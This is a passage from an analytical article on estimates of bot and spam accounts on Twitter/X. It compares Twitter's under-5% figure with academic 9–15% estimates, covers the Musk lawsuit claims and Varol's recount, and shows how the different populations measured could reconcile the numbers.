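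La Gatta et al. (2026) still used the honeypot dataset in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, training several detectors on it and on two newer collections. They also tested how well language models could classify accounts without training them for the task. On TwiBot-20, a benchmark where slightly over half the accounts are bots, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 57%, about what random guessing would give, and a recall of 38%. Giving it four worked examples lowered both. Much stronger models now exist, so this isn't a good test of what AI can do.

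Benchmarks have also grown. TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts, according to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), and a 2025 system called BotBR reportedly achieved the best results on it. But even a perfect score on TwiBot-22 wouldn't show how many people the 2017 models mistook for bots among the frequent English-language posters of 2015.

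## Twitter's case for under 5%, and the recount of 2022

Twitter had private information about its accounts that neither the Indiana researchers nor their academic critics could see. For years it estimated that fewer than 5% of its users were false or spam accounts. This estimate and the 9–15% estimate cover different kinds of account and are shares of different groups of users, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

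### What Twitter told the Senate

After Senator Warner cited the 15% figure at the November 2017 hearing, he asked Twitter in writing how it would help researchers if their number was wrong. Sean Edgett, the company's acting general counsel, replied in Twitter's *Questions for the Record* (2018) that a review of a representative sample put false or spam accounts at less than 5% of monthly active users (MAUs), and that outside researchers often overestimated the number.

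Edgett mainly argued that outsiders lacked the necessary data. Twitter could check an account's email address, phone number and login history, but it withheld these from researchers to protect users' privacy. This information could expose bots that outsiders had missed and clear real people they had mistaken for bots. Fifty accounts with nothing in common on their public pages might share a phone number, and a profile that looks automated might belong to someone who logs in from the same phone every morning.

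He also argued that the public data stream was misleading, because accounts that Twitter's tools removed could still appear in it. This is a reasonable objection to counting every account that appears in the stream. It probably matters less for the 2017 estimate, because the team later downloaded each account's recent tweets, and Twitter didn't supply the tweets of accounts it had already suspended.

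Edgett also complained that Botometer was "inherently imprecise" because it was trained on people's judgements about which accounts were bots. That is true, but Twitter's own estimate also depended on judgement. In its *Form 10-Q* (2016), a quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Twitter acknowledged that it "applied significant judgment" and that the actual number of false or spam accounts could be higher than its estimate.

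Outsiders couldn't check the review because Edgett gave the senators no sample size, no criteria and no percentage more exact than "less than 5%". He also wrote that outside estimates were sometimes too high by "large orders of magnitude", which is hard to reconcile with his own figure, since 15% is three times 5%. For 15% to be two orders of magnitude too high, the true share would have to be 0.15%, and Twitter never offered evidence of a share that low.

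The company's figure also covers only the spam accounts it had failed to catch, because Twitter removed those it identified from its user numbers before making the estimate. The estimate excluded permitted automation too.

### The 8.5% that wasn't a count of bots

Twitter's filings contain another percentage that people often mistake for its estimate of bots. Varol and colleagues did so in 2017, citing the company's 2014 filing for an upper estimate of 8.5%.

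The filing covered the quarter to 30 June 2014. In the passage quoted in TIME's *Twitter Refutes Report That 23 Million Active Users Are Bots*, the company reported that up to about 8.5% of active users used third-party apps that "may have automatically contacted our servers for regular updates". If an app on someone's phone fetched new tweets every few minutes, for example, Twitter would count the owner as active even if they weren't using the phone. Twitter was warning investors that some "active" users might not be doing anything.

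Reporters took the 8.5% figure as an admission about bots. It amounted to 23 million of Twitter's 271 million monthly users. In *Twitter reports 23 million users are actually 'bots'*, Pulliam-Moore (2014) wrote for PBS NewsHour that the filing disclosed how many users were human. Twitter replied that the figure had nothing to do with tweeting and concerned people reading tweets in other companies' apps, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Twitter denies report that 23 million users are not human*.

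The 2016 filing has almost the same sentence, with "less than 8.5%" as of December 2015. It gives the estimate for false or spam accounts, less than 5%, separately in the preceding paragraph. Some of the 8.5% may have been bots, since Twitter's spokesperson told TIME that it was hard to know whether the apps could also post automatically. But other bots could have posted through software outside this group, so the total share of bots could have been higher or lower than 8.5%.

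### Musk's challenge

By 2022 Twitter was applying its under-5% estimate to a different group of users. In 2019 it had replaced MAUs with "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU), meaning accounts that logged in on a given day through its website, an app able to show adverts, or a paid product. An account didn't have to post or see an advert to count. Twitter averaged 229 million mDAU in early 2022.

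Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In May he declared the deal "on hold" until he could verify the 5% figure, and he suggested at a conference in Miami that the true share might be 20%, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, replied in a series of tweets that many accounts that look fake belong to real people, while some of the most dangerous spam accounts look legitimate, according to the Review's *Musk's Twitter bid and the bot complication*.

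Musk tried to withdraw on 8 July, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. His response was to accuse the company of fraud. In the court filing, Musk (2022), in *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff’s Verified Complaint*, reported that his experts had used Botometer to score accounts in the Firehose, Twitter's full stream of public activity, during the first week of July. They classified 33% of the visible accounts as false or spam. "Visible" meant that an account had publicly tweeted, retweeted or liked something, and such accounts made up only about 30% of mDAU. Even if every silent account was genuine, the filing argued, false or spam accounts would make up

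0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 10%

of mDAU, or more than 20 million accounts.

Musk called this 10% a conservative floor. He was right that the estimate is lowest if none of the silent users are false accounts, but the 33% could easily have been too high. Botometer detects automation, so it can flag permitted bots that Twitter didn't count as spam, and it also flags some people. If half of the flagged accounts were people or permitted bots, the floor would drop to 5%.

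Twitter (2022) also replied that many accounts in the Firehose weren't in mDAU. A program that posted through Twitter's developer interface, without ever opening the website or an app that could show adverts, would appear in the Firehose but wouldn't count as a daily user. Multiplying by 30% doesn't correct for this if the 33% came from all visible accounts. The company also pointed out that Botometer had earlier that year rated Musk's own account as very likely a bot. One mistake, though embarrassing, doesn't show how often the tool was wrong.

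### Was Twitter's own sample good enough?

The lawsuit revealed how Twitter produced its figure. Twitter's reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen mDAU accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter, using public and private data. More than one person reviewed each account. Musk objected that 100 accounts was a tiny fraction of all daily users, and Twitter called this an elementary statistical error.

Twitter was right about that, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many accounts are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population. If reviewers found that 5% of 9,000 randomly chosen accounts were false or spam, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.5% to 5.5%.

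A large sample doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes. If 9% of accounts were false or spam and the reviewers recognised only half of them, they would report 4.5%, however many accounts they examined. Having several people check each account would catch careless errors, but not a fake that fooled all of them. Twitter's reviewers could see private data, so they were less likely to be fooled than the 2017 annotators, but it's hard to know how much less likely because the company never published a test of their accuracy.

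Musk's more interesting objection was that Twitter didn't remove suspended accounts from its earlier user counts. According to the counterclaims, Twitter's mDAU for the first quarter of 2022 included over 14 million accounts that the company suspended that quarter. Twitter's executives argued that the effect on the average was trivial because the company caught spam so quickly.

Since mDAU is a daily average, the effect depends on how long the accounts lasted. If each of the 14 million was active on five of the quarter's 90 days, they added about 0.8 million to the average, or 0.3% of mDAU. If each was active on 45 days, they added 7 million, or 3%. Musk had some evidence that Twitter didn't always remove accounts quickly. Of the accounts it suspended in the last quarter of 2021, 4.7 million had already counted as users in the quarter before. But some of these may have been genuine accounts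 that were later hacked, and Twitter may have suspended others for reasons unrelated to spam.

### What Musk's own analysts found

Musk's team also hired two data firms. One, the Israeli company Cyabra, had attracted his camp's attention in May by tweeting that the "elusive number" was 13.7%, according to *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter's Many Fake Accounts*, an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. Cyabra had used public data for that estimate. When it repeated the analysis for Musk with Firehose data, it got 11%.

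The other firm, CounterAction, estimated 5.3%, with 90% confidence, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Twitter's lawyers said at a hearing covered by Business Insider that both firms reported to Musk the day before he sent his termination letter. Musk claimed in that letter that the true number was "wildly higher" than 5%, but the lawyers argued that his own analysts hadn't supported this claim, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022).

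An estimate of 5.3% isn't much higher than 5%. But CounterAction told the Associated Press that its report for the court, dated 18 July, less than two weeks later, put the spam rate among monetizable accounts at no less than 10%. The rate was possibly as high as 14.2%, depending on the method. Even the low end was nearly double the firm's earlier estimate, so its choice of method evidently mattered a great deal. The confidence level attached to the 5.3% wouldn't have captured that uncertainty.

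Ferrara and Menczer, who both worked on the 2017 paper, advised opposite sides. Ferrara was due to testify for Musk and had prepared about 350 pages of analysis and supporting documents, which remained confidential. Twitter had consulted Menczer earlier in the year. Speaking as an academic, he guessed that the problem was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed".

No court decided who was right, because Musk agreed to go ahead two weeks before the trial and completed the purchase on 27 October. Twitter's lawyers had argued that the merger agreement never mentioned spam accounts, and that an error in the company's SEC filings would release Musk only if it had a "material adverse effect" on the business. If the case had gone to trial, a judge could have accepted that argument without deciding how many accounts were false.

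### Varol's recount

While the two sides argued, Varol made a new estimate from a public archive of streamed tweets. He used BotometerLite, a simpler version of the group's tool that needs only profile information, so it can score an account as it looked in the past. This let him include accounts that had since disappeared, which matters for any later count because bots are probably more likely than people to disappear.

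Of the accounts in the archive, 11.3% had disappeared within the past year. Varol calculated the share of bots in three ways:

| Method | Share that looked like bots |
|---|---|
| Score only the surviving accounts, from their current profiles | 8.6% |
| Score all accounts, from their profiles when they tweeted | 16.5% |
| Add every deleted account to the bots among the survivors | About 20% |

The last figure counts every missing account as a bot. These were 11.3% of the accounts, and an estimated 8.6% of the remaining 88.7% were bots, so the total is 0.113 + 0.887 × 0.086, or about 19%. Varol considers this an overestimate because people also delete their own accounts. He thinks the 8.6% may be an underestimate because Twitter had already suspended some of the bots.

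The 16.5% figure relies on neither assumption, and it suggests that most of the deleted accounts had looked like bots. If 8.6% of the remaining accounts also looked like bots when they tweeted, about 79% of the deleted accounts must have looked like bots for the total to reach 16.5%. That fits Twitter's claim that it was removing a lot of spam. It also means that two researchers could study the same tweets a year apart and get estimates that differ by a factor of two.

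Varol concluded that the 2017 range was still reasonable. His results are compatible with it but don't independently confirm it, because he scored accounts with a tool from the same family, which also mistakes some people for bots. He also counted accounts that appeared in the stream, without the 2017 requirement that they post about once a day.

### How both sides could be right

Varol suggests that Twitter's estimate may have been lower because mDAU included people who logged in only to read. The effect can be large. On a hypothetical platform with 100 million users, 40 million of whom post, there are 4.8 million bots if 12% of those who post are bots and everyone else is a person. A researcher who studies the public stream would report 12% and the company would report 4.8%, both correctly, because the company also counts users who don't post.

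More generally, if *v* is the share of users who post, *b* the share of bots among them and *s* the share among silent users, then

share of all users that are bots = *vb* + (1 − *v*)*s*

Musk's filing gives an actual value for *v*. If only 30% of mDAU were publicly active and none of the silent accounts were bots, even the top of the 2017 range would be 0.30 × 15% = 4.5% of mDAU, which is under Twitter's 5% limit. The comparison is rough because the 2017 team studied frequent English-language posters in 2015, while Musk's 30% includes anyone who liked a tweet in 2022.

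The result also depends heavily on *s*, which outsiders can't measure. In the imaginary example, if 3% of the silent users were bots, the overall share would rise from 4.8% to 6.6%. These silent bots would include accounts that exist only to inflate someone's follower count, if they logged in.

The two estimates are therefore compatible, though either or both could still be wrong. But when Edgett defended Twitter to the Senate in 2018, he said the researchers had overcounted, not that they had studied a different population. The claim of overcounting was much stronger, and he offered no public evidence for it.

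Yang and Menczer think the argument over one overall percentage misses the point. In their 2022 article on Inforrm, they report more bot activity in discussions of cryptocurrency than in discussions of cats. Each user sees only certain people and topics, so it makes little difference to them whether the total is 5% or 20%. The total also doesn't show what the bots do. Yang and Menczer add that verified, high-profile accounts openly spread misinformation about COVID-19.

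This argument is good if the aim is to protect users or public debate, but it is less convincing for advertisers, who pay to reach people and want to know roughly how many there are. Advertisers would still need a percentage weighted by who sees adverts, which could differ from the share of all daily users. Musk's experts estimated that false or spam accounts made up about 14% of the mDAU that saw any adverts, compared with at least 10% of mDAU overall.

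### Who can count now

After the takeover, these counts became harder for outsiders to repeat. The company, which Musk renamed X, ended free access to its data in 2023. Botometer, which had depended on that access, switched to displaying stored scores based on data from before June 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Musk had also taken the company private, which ended the quarterly filings that included Twitter's own estimate.

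Better access to public data would let researchers estimate *b* again, but not *s*, because only X has records of which accounts log in without posting.

Platforms announce how many accounts they remove, but these totals don't show what share of their accounts are bots. Before Musk took over, Twitter said it removed about a million spam accounts a day, or about 365 million a year, which is about one and a half times its 238 million daily users. Most of these accounts never became part of the user base, because Twitter caught them as they signed up or soon afterwards. A rise in the removals X reports could mean that it is catching more of its existing bots or that more bots are signing up.
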